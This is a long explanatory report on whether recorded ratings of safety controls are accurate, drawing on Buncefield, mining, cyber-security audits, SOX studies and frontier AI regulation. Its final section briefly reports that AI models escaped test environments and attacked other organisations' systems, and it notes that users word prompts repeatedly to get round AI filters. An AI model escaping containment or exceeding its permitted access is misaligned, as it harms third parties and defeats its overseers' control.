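On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to the tank. According to *Buncefield*, the official investigation published in 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, the gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The screen then showed a constant level, too low to set off any of the three alarms, while the tank kept filling. The switch didn't respond either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the top of the tank, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across before exploding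 just after 6 a.m. Nobody died, but more than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

People at the depot already knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, who never established the cause. The defects log did not show how often the gauge stuck, and the operations manager did not know either. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge system was becoming unreliable.

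The problem with the switch was harder to see. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that the tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, was a type that nobody could check. The switch fitted in July 2004 had a test lever, which staff raised to set off the alarm circuit as a full tank would. They then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch was disabled if the lever dropped any lower. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they left it off, and nobody at the depot knew that it mattered. The switch could therefore pass its test and be disabled as soon as the test was over.

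This breaks an assumption behind λT/2, which is that a device works just after each test. If the test leaves the switch disabled, its PFD is 1 until somebody notices, and more frequent tests don't help. To catch this, staff would have had to check the lever's position after the test as well as the alarm during it.

The gauge also failed far more often than a typical analysis would assume. It failed 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 a year, whereas Chambers's example uses 0.1 a year for a gauge that sticks or reads low. Staff caught many of the faults, so the comparison exaggerates the danger, but a company that put the usual figure in its worksheet would have badly underestimated how often this gauge failed.

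Each of the two controls was meant to work if the other failed, but managers never looked at their faults together. By the first week of April 2004, people knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet the tank stayed in use for about three months until a new switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank had no working switch for at least nine months. Several supervisors did not realise that nobody had ever connected the red emergency stop button shown on the screen. A register could have listed the gauge, the switch and the button as three controls against overfilling, although none of them would have stopped the petrol that night.

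Independent auditors had visited the depot. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, their audits focused on whether systems were in place and did not check whether staff used them or whether the systems were effective.

### Where the failure rates come from

After the explosion, an official task group recommended LOPA for working out how reliable the overfill protection at fuel depots needed to be. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the studies that companies submitted. Estimates of how often an event that could overfill a tank would occur ranged from about 12 times a year to once in roughly 4,000 years. The sites handled different fuels in different ways, but that seems unlikely to explain a 50,000-fold difference.

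Many of the studies used the standard's PFD of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, without evidence from the site to support it. Some counted the gauge or the low number of staff on site more than once. One reduced the risk by a further 80% for staff training, which the reviewers thought was not a valid use of the method. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

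However, the reviewers could find these mistakes because the companies had written down each number and shown the multiplication. Nobody could have traced an error this way if the companies had rated their controls "adequate". The reviewers also supported the usual recommendation to install a more reliable system to prevent overfilling. A rough calculation can be good enough for that decision even if it is too rough to show that the risk is one in a million.

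Better failure rates take a long time to collect. By the same calculation as for a clean sample of tests, it takes about 115 device-years without a failure to support a rate of 0.02 failures a year with 90% confidence. A depot with five switches would need 23 years, so companies pool their records. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) gives failure rates based on field experience with safety equipment, with separate rates for some devices by size or use. A plant still has to decide whether its own equipment is similar enough, and whether it is maintained as well as the equipment in the data.

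The probability that a person will act correctly is even harder to estimate. HSE describes 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly on demand. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it might be as low as 0.01. Tiredness and other work can make failure much more likely. Supervisors at Buncefield worked 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes 84 hours in seven days.

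Controls that rely on people are also rarely independent. A Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) presentation notes that the operator who runs a process often also has to respond when it goes wrong. Someone who has misread the situation may then dismiss the alarm for the same reason. Multiplying the two error probabilities as if the errors were independent would therefore understate the probability of an accident.

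### A short list of controls in mining

Mining companies have instead handled controls that are hard to quantify by picking the few that matter most and checking them repeatedly on site. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry association, set out nine steps for this in its *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide*, first published in 2015. A mine identifies the events it most needs to prevent, lists the controls and selects the critical ones. It then defines how each should perform, makes somebody accountable for it, verifies its performance and responds if it falls short. ICMM reasoned that companies often understood the risks behind accidents but had not always implemented the controls effectively, according to Mining Technology's *underground safety*.

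Suppose a mine wants to stop trucks from hitting workers on foot. It might list 30 controls, from warning signs to training, and select three as critical. One of the three is a barrier between the road and the walkway. "Barrier in good condition" would be a poor performance standard because two supervisors could disagree about it. A better standard would be "at least one metre high, with no gaps between the workshop and the gate", which a supervisor can check by walking along the barrier.

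Some critical controls are human actions, such as stopping a truck before a crossing. For these, Wolters Kluwer (2020) suggests a decision tree of four yes-or-no statements, with a source of data for each and an example of how often to collect it. A mine can use the tree to determine whether the control is acceptably effective and which statement, if any, was false.

The mine could estimate a PFD from its checks, although neither method requires one. If supervisors made 200 unannounced visits at random times and found the barrier open on six, it was out of action about 3% of the time, which suggests a PFD of about 0.03.

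A short list makes frequent checks practical, but controls left off it may get less attention. A mine chooses the list by judgement, so a mistake in choosing can go unnoticed even when every check finds the listed controls working. ICMM published a new edition of its critical control management guide in April 2026. *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports that the new edition has stronger criteria for selecting and verifying controls and adds readiness checks and assessments of a company's maturity.

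### Reliability in cybersecurity

The FAIR Institute, which promotes measuring information risk in financial terms, has a model closer to the engineers' approach. The institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* separates a control's intended efficacy, or how well it performs when everything is in order, from its degraded efficacy, or how well it performs when something is wrong. The control's operational efficacy combines the two according to how often it degrades and for how long.

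For a control that either works fully or not at all, the operational efficacy is the share of the year in which it works. The model estimates this as

(1 − F/365)^D

where F is the number of times a year that the control degrades and D is how many days each lapse lasts. A control that lapses once a year for 36 days has an operational efficacy of about 91%. If staff find and fix the problem within seven days, it rises to about 98%, although the product they bought is no better.

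The institute illustrates this with a firewall in front of a website that holds customers' data. Without the firewall, the chance of a breach over the next year is 10%, and a breach would cost $10 million. The firewall lapses twice a year and staff check it every 90 days, so a lapse lasts 45 days on average, half the test interval, as in λT/2. The firewall works about 78% of the time and reduces the chance of a breach to about 2%, a reduction worth roughly $800,000 a year. Later in the example, the institute mentions weekly checks, which don't fit the 45 days. With weekly checks, a lapse would last 3.5 days on average, the firewall would work 98% of the time, and the chance of a breach would be about 0.2%.

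The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), the formal standard, adds coverage, which is how many of the relevant systems or threats a control applies to. It calls the other two attributes capability and reliability. An excellent firewall that rarely lapses may still protect only half of an organisation's servers. The standard also distinguishes controls that can each prevent a loss alone from those that depend on each other. For example, logging detects an intruder only if somebody reviews the logs. If logging and review each work 90% of the time, independently, detection works only 81% of the time.

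The main weakness is again a lack of data. The institute accepts that organisations may have no records of how often some controls lapse, and suggests starting with experts' estimates or industry benchmarks. This makes the assumptions clearer, but a figure such as 45 days may still be an expert's guess. *Control Physiology* (2026) notes that the model had so far remained theoretical, and simulates controls that degrade over time and compete for a limited repair budget. The simulation revealed weaknesses that an analysis with fixed effectiveness figures did not predict. One reason to expect this is that the systems that monitor controls can also degrade, so lapses may last longest when they are most numerous.

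### When conditions change or somebody is looking for the gap

A failure rate is based on past conditions, which may not last. The amount of fuel passing through the Buncefield depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. With more deliveries and fuller tanks, there were more occasions when the gauge and the switch might be needed. On the night of the explosion, the pipeline flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge, leaving them less time to react. An accurate PFD for the switch would not have reflected either change, because both affected the demands on it.

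The calculations also assume that a demand is no more likely to arrive when the control is down. That is reasonable for most equipment failures, since a pump, for example, is no more likely to leak when its alarm is broken. The assumption is wrong when someone keeps testing the control, such as a burglar who tries the doors every night or a person who tries one wording after another to get past an AI model's safeguards.

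The firewall shows how large the error can be. It is down about 22% of the time, so a criminal who attacks once, on a random day, has about a 22% chance of finding it down. If its two lapses a year come at random, there is an 86% chance of at least one in any given year, and a criminal who tries every day will find any lapse that occurs. Coverage has the same problem. A firewall on 90% of servers might stop 90% of attacks that choose a server at random, but hardly any by a criminal who can tell which servers are unprotected.

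Organisations can hire skilled testers to attack their controls, and the results are much better evidence than a failure rate from ordinary use. But if the testers don't get in, the organisation knows only that they failed in the time they had. It can't convert that into a probability that the control would stop an attacker with more time or a new method.

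## How often are the recorded ratings wrong?

Nobody knows how often control ratings are wrong across organisations. Finding out would require taking a random sample of ratings and testing every control behind them, which no study seems to have done. The partial evidence comes from public audits, company accounts, a banking inquiry and experiments on particular controls. Many of the favourable ratings that have been checked had little evidence to support them, but most of the checks covered only a few organisations or one kind of control.

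The checks also looked for different things. An auditor may find that a control does not work, or only that nobody can show that it does. A control can also run as planned but barely reduce the risk. A rating of "effective" is unjustified in all these cases, but the organisation may be much safer in some than in others.

### Auditors who checked self-ratings

Australian government agencies must grade their own cyber-security, partly against the Essential Eight, the set of measures on Welcome Health's list of controls. Auditors have checked these grades several times.

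In 2021 the Audit Office of New South Wales examined nine lead agencies in areas such as health, education and transport, partly to verify the accuracy of their self-assessments (*Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy*). All nine had overstated their performance on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven could not produce evidence to support their Essential Eight ratings.

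All nine agencies overstated at least one rating, but this is consistent with a wide range of error rates. They made 180 ratings between them, so one overstatement each would be an error rate of only 5%. Some of the mistakes were basic, though. According to the trade publication FST, two agencies reported that they had an approved cyber-security plan, but the auditor found that neither had one, which anyone could have discovered by asking to see the plans.

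Only five of 104 agencies in the state rated themselves at level three or higher on a five-point scale. An agency that gives its controls a low rating may still be overrating them.

The ANAO has made similar checks on federal bodies. In 2017–18 it compared what three entities reported about four core measures with what they had in place. In a 2020–21 audit, it checked whether entities that reported fully implementing any of those measures had reported accurately. Two later rounds looked at entities that had rated themselves "managing", the level the government required. iTnews reported the results in *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* and *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*.

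| Audit | Self-ratings checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Three entities' compliance with the four core measures | Two were accurate |
| 2020–21 | Three entities' claims of full implementation | One was accurate; the other two were each wrong about one measure |
| First "managing" round | Five entities, out of 18 assessed | One had appropriate evidence |
| Second "managing" round, a year later | Two entities, out of 19 assessed | Both had evidence |

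Entities could fully support only 6 of the 13 self-ratings, even though they knew an auditor might check. This is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, because the sample is tiny, the same entity may appear more than once and the audits covered different questions. Some entities that lacked evidence may also have had working controls. The last row suggests that entities can rate themselves accurately, perhaps because the previous round had made them more careful about claiming the higher level.

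An organisation's ratings can fall because it assesses its controls more carefully. Only one of 22 large federal bodies that must implement the Essential Eight reported full compliance as at 30 June 2025, compared with five a year earlier, according to the ANAO. The ANAO explains that reported maturity can fall because of changes to the entity, the requirements or how the entity assesses itself. In the last case, the entity's security may be no worse than before, and its ratings may be more accurate.

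Some organisations record other measures to compensate for a control they have not fully implemented. The department that runs Australia's Parliament House did this for seven of the Essential Eight cyber security strategies, but its approach to all seven fell short of the standard needed to address the risk, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. If the department had listed these measures in a register without testing them, readers could have thought it had closed the gaps.

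### Inconsistent ratings in New South Wales

Readers can sometimes spot doubtful ratings without testing anything. *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025), by the Audit Office of New South Wales, analyses the returns that state agencies sent in 2024 to Cyber Security NSW, the government's central cyber-security office. In these returns, 27 agencies listed 152 cyber risks with a residual rating of significant, high or extreme.

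Agencies rated their own controls "largely" or "totally" ineffective for 28 of the 152 risks. These ratings may well be accurate, and they show that some agencies do report weak controls. But agencies had not told their own audit and risk committees about 39 of the 152 risks, and for 60 of the 152 they gave no date by which they planned to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Other entries were harder to reconcile. Ten risks with "substantially effective" controls fell from extreme or high to moderate, but another 12 with the same control rating did not fall at all. The auditors suggest that such inconsistencies may indicate inaccurate assessments, although a good control can reduce a risk without moving it into a lower band. Managers had accepted three further risks, which normally means leaving them as they are, yet they recorded two as falling from extreme to high and rated the treatment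 plan for the third "fully effective".

The returns also hid some weak agencies. Departments could submit one report for a whole group, so only 66 reports covered 177 agencies, and a group's average could look respectable even if one agency had poor controls. Agencies also did not have to report whether controls run by outside suppliers met the policy.

### Compliance without testing

Many ratings may be right or wrong without anybody knowing, because nobody has tested the controls. The Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, asks federal entities about fraud every year. McAlister and Bricknell (2025), in *Fraud against the Commonwealth 2023–24*, report the answers of 157 entities:

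| When the entity last tested its fraud controls | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| During 2023–24 | 59 | 38% |
| During 2022–23 | 16 | 10% |
| Had not tested them | 51 | 32% |

The other 31 entities are not in any of these groups. The ANAO says the 51 had not tested their controls in the previous two years.

Most of the entities nevertheless reported full compliance with the government's fraud rule. For example, 88 of the 97 core government bodies said they fully complied with the requirement to have an appropriate mechanism for detecting fraud. An entity could comply fully without knowing whether its mechanisms worked, because the rule required suitable mechanisms and testing was only a suggestion at the time. Reviewing paperwork was also more common than testing controls. During the year, 79% of the core bodies reviewed their fraud control plans.

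The core bodies were required to respond to this survey, so it avoids the common problem of selecting organisations because someone suspected a weakness. However, the entities described their own testing, and some may have counted a quick discussion as a test.

Testing has been compulsory since 1 July 2024 (ANAO, *Fraud and Corruption Control Arrangements*). The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Fraud and corruption against the Commonwealth 2024–25* (2026) is the first census to cover a year under the new rule, and 162 entities responded. More testing would not by itself show that ratings had become more accurate, because accuracy also depends on what the tests examine and whether staff act on the results.

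### Control weaknesses in large public bodies

Every year the ANAO examines the financial controls of 27 of the largest federal entities. Its interim audits found that the key elements of internal control were operating effectively at 13 entities in 2024–25 and at 13 in 2025–26.

The ANAO also judged key controls effective at the other 14 entities, "except for" particular findings. One moderate problem was enough to put an entity in this group, while the agriculture department had three minor ones and was still counted among the 13. The figure therefore measures how many large organisations have at least one notable weakness, rather than the number of controls that fail.

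The age of the weaknesses matters more for a risk register:

| Interim audits | Total findings | Left over from earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 118 | 92 (78%) |
| 2025–26 | 86 | 73 (85%) |

The total fell considerably, and the share of old findings rose partly because auditors raised only ten new ones in 2025–26. Still, about a fifth of all findings that year dated from 2022–23 or earlier. If the entities had kept rating the affected controls as effective, their registers would have been wrong for years after an auditor told them about the problem.

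The Attorney-General's Department was supposed to remove people's computer access when they left, and to review any cases where this happened late. In 2024–25 the auditors found the reviews too slow, and the department agreed to improve them. In 2025–26 neither control was working, and the auditors identified people who had used the finance system after leaving. A register that listed both controls and treated the promised improvement as complete would have greatly overstated the department's protection.

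Auditors found weaknesses in the controls and governance of more than half of 26 large New South Wales agencies in 2025–26, according to Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit*.

The ANAO's performance audits, which examine how well a programme or organisation is run, provide a broader figure. The ANAO reports that 67% of these audits' findings on risk management were mixed or negative. This doesn't mean that 67% of ratings were wrong, because each finding is the result on one audit sub-criterion and can concern training, paperwork or reporting. For example, only 7% of permanent staff at the Northern Land Council completed risk management training over two years, and its register did not state whether risks exceeded the council's risk appetite. Both are bad signs, but the council's ratings could still have been right.

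In another case, the auditors did find a wrong rating. The Australian tax office had rated the risk that employers would not make compulsory pension contributions for their staff as "significant", but it had left out the revenue at stake. Including that revenue would have made the risk "high" and changed how managers escalated and treated it. Testing the controls would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the estimated consequence of the risk.

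The ANAO also found a correlation of 0.57 between the risk management findings and the overall conclusions of 40 audits. The risk management findings help determine the overall conclusion, so some correlation is almost inevitable, and the result is only weak evidence that better risk management leads to better results.

### Weaknesses that companies had not reported

Accounting researchers have studied this question by starting with known failures. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined American companies that had corrected their published accounts and whose original errors were linked to weak controls. Only about a third of these companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share declined over time.

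This result is easy to misread. It means that companies in the sample missed or concealed about two-thirds of the weaknesses, not that two-thirds of all favourable reports were false. A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose 60 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and 20 of the 60 report it:

| | Report a weakness | Report effective controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a material weakness | 20 | 40 | 60 |
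| Have no material weakness | 0 | 940 | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose 60 of 1,000 companies have a weakness and 20 of them report it. Two-thirds of the weaknesses go unreported, but only 40 of the 980 favourable reports, or about 4%, are wrong. If 300 of the companies had a weakness and a third of them reported it, 200 of the 900 favourable reports would be wrong, or about 22%. An investor deciding whether to trust a favourable report needs to know what share of favourable reports are wrong. A study of known failures cannot provide that figure without an estimate of how common weaknesses are.

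The sample of failures may also be biased in either direction. A company that notices a weakness can look harder for errors and correct them before publication, so it may never need to restate its accounts. That would make unreported weaknesses more common among companies that restate. But the sample also leaves out companies whose errors nobody has discovered, and few of those are likely to have reported a weakness.

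External auditors, who are supposed to catch what management misses, do not always do the testing that AS 2201 requires. PCAOB inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, the firm had not obtained enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

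### A bank's controls on paper

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest, was late in sending the authorities more than 53,000 reports of large cash deposits between 2012 and 2015. A coding error affecting its deposit machines caused the delay. The bank kept sending other reports, so the reporting system appeared to be working.

After this and other scandals, APRA appointed a panel to examine the bank's governance. In its 2018 final report, the panel said that the bank's operational risk framework "worked better on paper than in practice" and that its compliance function was immature and under-resourced. It also found that years of financial success had made the bank less alert to other kinds of risk. APRA required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital.

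The bank had the committees, policies and risk assessments that a standard would ask for, so an outsider checking whether these existed would have found little wrong, as the auditors at Buncefield did. But the panel investigated this bank because things had already gone wrong, and it did not measure how many of the bank's control ratings were mistaken. The case shows that a large, well-funded organisation can understand its controls poorly, but not how common this is.

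### Controls that staff carry out and that do little

The evidence so far mostly concerns controls that were missing, broken or untested. A control can also pass every check that it is operating and still have little effect. The best-studied example is training against phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. They sent these employees ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who fell for one received different kinds of training or, in the control group, none. Trained employees had a failure rate only about 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained ones. They also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had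 completed their annual security course and whether they fell for a simulation.

One reason may be that most people spent very little time on the training page. As with Welcome Health's fire training, completion figures would have been a poor guide to behaviour, here the number of employees who would click on the next phishing email.

An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), followed about 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months. Training that appeared after someone clicked failed as a preventive control. It did not make employees more resilient and may have made some more likely to fall for later emails. However, employees were useful as a detective control, because their reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly.

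These experiments measured reactions to simulated emails, and training may have benefits that click counts miss, so they do not show that all security training is useless. Other controls have better evidence. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed research on which security controls work and found good support for measures including exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates promptly. Much of that research compares companies that use a control with companies that do not, so part of the apparent benefit may come from the companies that use it being better run in general.

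To learn whether its own training changes behaviour, an organisation needs a comparison group, which few control tests include.

### Self-assessment and the pressure to report green

Even when nobody is dishonest, ratings go wrong partly because organisations ask people to grade their own work. At Creative Australia, the government's arts funding body, staff judged the fraud controls subjectively, using their knowledge of the risk environment, apart from some checks by internal auditors and tests of the computer systems by outside firms. At the federal environment department, some of the people reviewing the activity of powerful user accounts could review their own activity.

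Independent checks would catch some of these errors, but governments have been slow to carry them out. Cyber Security NSW announced that it would audit agencies' self-assessments from 2020–21. By February 2023 it had not audited any, even though earlier work had found agencies' ratings inconsistent and inaccurate, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber Security NSW* (2023). In the 2024 returns, 59% of reporting agencies still had no independent assurance over the information they submitted.

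Many organisations summarise ratings with traffic-light colours, and managers have reasons to prefer green. A red rating can bring extra work, awkward questions and a smaller bonus, and a mistaken green rating may never be discovered. The panel on Commonwealth Bank criticised the bank's pay arrangements because senior managers had suffered few financial consequences for poor risk management.

American companies face a similar problem. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, studied what happened after companies restated their accounts. They found no evidence that companies were more likely to be penalised for having failed to report a weakness. Lawsuits and the replacement of managers and auditors were more common at companies that had reported one. Perhaps those companies had worse problems, or the earlier report gave investors evidence to use in court. Either way, a manager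 who looked at these outcomes would see little reason to report a weakness.

Some people may barely think about the declaration they sign. Seven of the nine agencies in the 2021 New South Wales audit had not adapted the template's standard wording to their own situation.

### Old tests and quiet years

A rating that is right when recorded can also be wrong a year later. In May 2024, 32% of the listed owners of fraud controls at Australia's health department had left the department, and some of the remaining owners did not know they had this responsibility. The department had not carried out the six-monthly tests its plan required. The Australian National Audit Office rated the department's fraud arrangements "partly effective". From July 2024, a new framework gave the testing to a specialist branch.

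Many organisations also treat a lack of incidents as evidence that their controls work, but this evidence can be weak. Suppose the hospital needs a control about once every five years and thinks there is a 50% chance that it works. Even if the control were useless, the hospital would have a 55% chance of getting through three years without an incident. If a working control always prevents an incident, three years without one would raise the chance that the control works only to about 65%.

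Fraud controls are harder to judge because a year with few recorded cases may mean that nobody noticed the fraud. In the 2023–24 census, the 44 smallest entities, with up to 100 staff each, recorded four allegations of fraud between them, while the six largest recorded 281,325. Large entities make far more payments and attract more fraud, but they may also have better ways of finding it. Automatic processes, such as software alerts, were the main means of detection in 90% of finalised external fraud cases. An entity without such systems could record no fraud because its detective controls are weak, and then cite that record as proof that its preventive controls are strong.

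A New Zealand taskforce led by the Serious Fraud Office similarly found that public agencies were almost certainly under-reporting fraud by their employees because some had inadequate controls to prevent and detect it, according to RNZ's *Internal fraud and corruption under-reported, new report shows* (2026).

Loss figures have the same problem. Australian entities reported external fraud losses of about A$110.7 million for 2024–25, but this covers only substantiated allegations where the entity could put a figure on the loss, which just 20 entities did. The Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre's *Fraud and Corruption Against the Commonwealth 2024–25* (2026) warns that the true scale is likely to be significantly higher.

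### Do the samples exaggerate the problem?

The 67% figure may not hold for ratings in general, because the auditor-general chooses which programmes to examine. If auditors choose weak organisations, or the weakest part of each one, their results will make ratings seem worse than they are. This is less of a concern with the ANAO's financial audits, which cover entities that account for at least 94% of the government's assets, liabilities, income and spending. The nine agencies in New South Wales were also the lead agencies for their areas of government, rather than a group suspected of problems.

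A bigger problem is that the direct checks of self-ratings all concern cyber-security, where attackers keep finding new methods and governments keep tightening the requirements. A rating for a fire door probably stays accurate for longer. The 6 out of 13 result is therefore not a reliable guide to ratings for smoke alarms or payment checks.

Known disasters are an even worse basis for an estimate. Investigators study a bank or a fuel depot after something has gone wrong, and rarely visit the many similar places where the ratings were right. The disasters are useful for learning how ratings fail, but an error rate calculated from them would be far too high.

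Some selection effects instead hide overrated controls. Agencies in New South Wales have to report a cyber risk only if its residual rating is significant or worse. If an agency wrongly believes that a control is excellent, it will give the risk a low residual rating and leave it out of the return. The 152 reported risks are therefore those that agencies acknowledged were still serious, and the most inflated control ratings are likely to be missing.

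Auditors also have less reason to look for ratings that are too low. Underrating a control does not embarrass anyone, although the organisation may waste money strengthening it. There is therefore much more evidence about overrating than about underrating. Estimating how often ratings are wrong in either direction would require a sample that was not chosen for its problems.

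## What must frontier AI developers record about their safeguards?

The largest frontier AI developers must publish a policy on how they manage catastrophic risks and report on each new model around the time they release it. No rule requires them to keep a risk register in the usual form or to rate each safeguard. The European Union's code for AI developers comes closest, because it calls for test results and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. American state laws mostly require developers to describe their own procedures and follow them.

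Suppose a developer runs a filter that blocks users' requests for help with biological weapons. A useful record would show which risk the filter addresses, how often it fails when people try to get round it, when it was last tested and how much risk remains. The rules differ in how many of these facts the developer must record and who can read them.

### Europe's report on each model

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks such as those to public health and security. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels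 Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it.

Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes two main documents. The first is a framework, which divides each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and outlines the safeguards that each tier calls for. The second is a Model Report, which usually covers one model and goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Signatories must always consider four risks:

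- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

In the Model Report, the developer would have to describe the filter, explain why it is robust enough against people who try to defeat it, and state its limitations. The developer would also have to include all test results relevant to understanding the risk and describe how it ran and scored the tests. The more the decision to release the model depends on the filter, the more thorough the testing must be. The developer has to consider whether the filter works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Few of the registers described earlier have a place to record that likelihood, although a filter's test results can go out of date as soon as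 somebody finds a new way round the filter.

The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to confirm a result. If the filter blocked all five requests, the 90% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 37%, by the formula for clean samples used earlier. But the samples let the AI Office see what the testers asked, and whether the requests were realistic or easy to block. The office can ask for more samples.

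The code sets no minimum effectiveness for safeguards and no scale for rating them. It also lets developers express the overall risk as a probability distribution, a cell in a matrix or a single word such as "moderate". Two developers with equally good filters could therefore report their risks in ways that nobody can compare.

### Measuring the risk without the safeguard

Signatories must compare the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out its abilities as far as they can. This is close to the comparison between residual and inherent risk. The developer must give its testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as one not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

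An AI developer can measure part of its inherent risk by asking a model the same dangerous questions with and without the filter, whereas Welcome Health can only estimate what its fire risk would be without alarms.

The test shows what the model would tell somebody, but it is still a matter of judgement how many people would try to build a weapon and how many would succeed. A filter that blocks 95% of test requests also doesn't necessarily reduce the risk by 95%, since attackers can keep trying.

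The code partly allows for this. A developer may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin, and the margin must take into account that people might circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards.

The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For the filter, one condition might be that somebody publishes a technique that gets most blocked requests through. Once the developer has recorded that condition, the AI Office can check whether it has occurred.

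### When the European record has to change

For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is as safe as one the office already has a report on.

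The first exemption is a poor fit for safeguards because users can discover new ways past a model's filter even when the model hasn't changed. The developer would still have to update the report if it had reason to believe that its case for release was materially weaker. But that duty depends on somebody noticing the problem, which scheduled testing would make more likely.

The developer must also assess its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines it, such as a safeguard becoming much less effective. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. These two questions roughly match the distinction between design and operation, but they apply to the whole framework rather than to each safeguard.

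The code sets few fixed intervals for checking individual safeguards. It requires developers to check, at least every six months, the list of people and software allowed to use an unreleased model's parameters, but it sets no such interval for the filter.

### Outside evaluators, public summaries and enforcement

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, and the code's instructions for those tests include assessing the safeguards. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. A developer can go without them only if the new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

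Under the code, senior managers should own each risk, a different executive should monitor how they manage it, and someone such as the head of internal audit should give the board assurance. The code does not call for a named owner for each safeguard.

The AI Office receives the full Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office agrees to accept an interim version first. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal trade secrets. Withholding the exact wording that defeats a filter is reasonable, but a summary could also leave out how often the filter failed.

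The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require further safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission (2026) describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool, with the formal powers in reserve.

The AI Office soon used one of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received it.

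The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg and reported in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems during the summer. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

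### California and New York: write a policy and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law specifically about frontier AI. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it.

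The statute requires the framework to describe how the developer applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate before releasing a model, and uses third parties to assess whether they are effective. It does not prescribe a test, a minimum standard or the use of any particular third party. Because developers must do what their frameworks promise, the law may encourage them to draft cautiously, for example by promising to review safeguards "as appropriate" rather than to test a filter every month.

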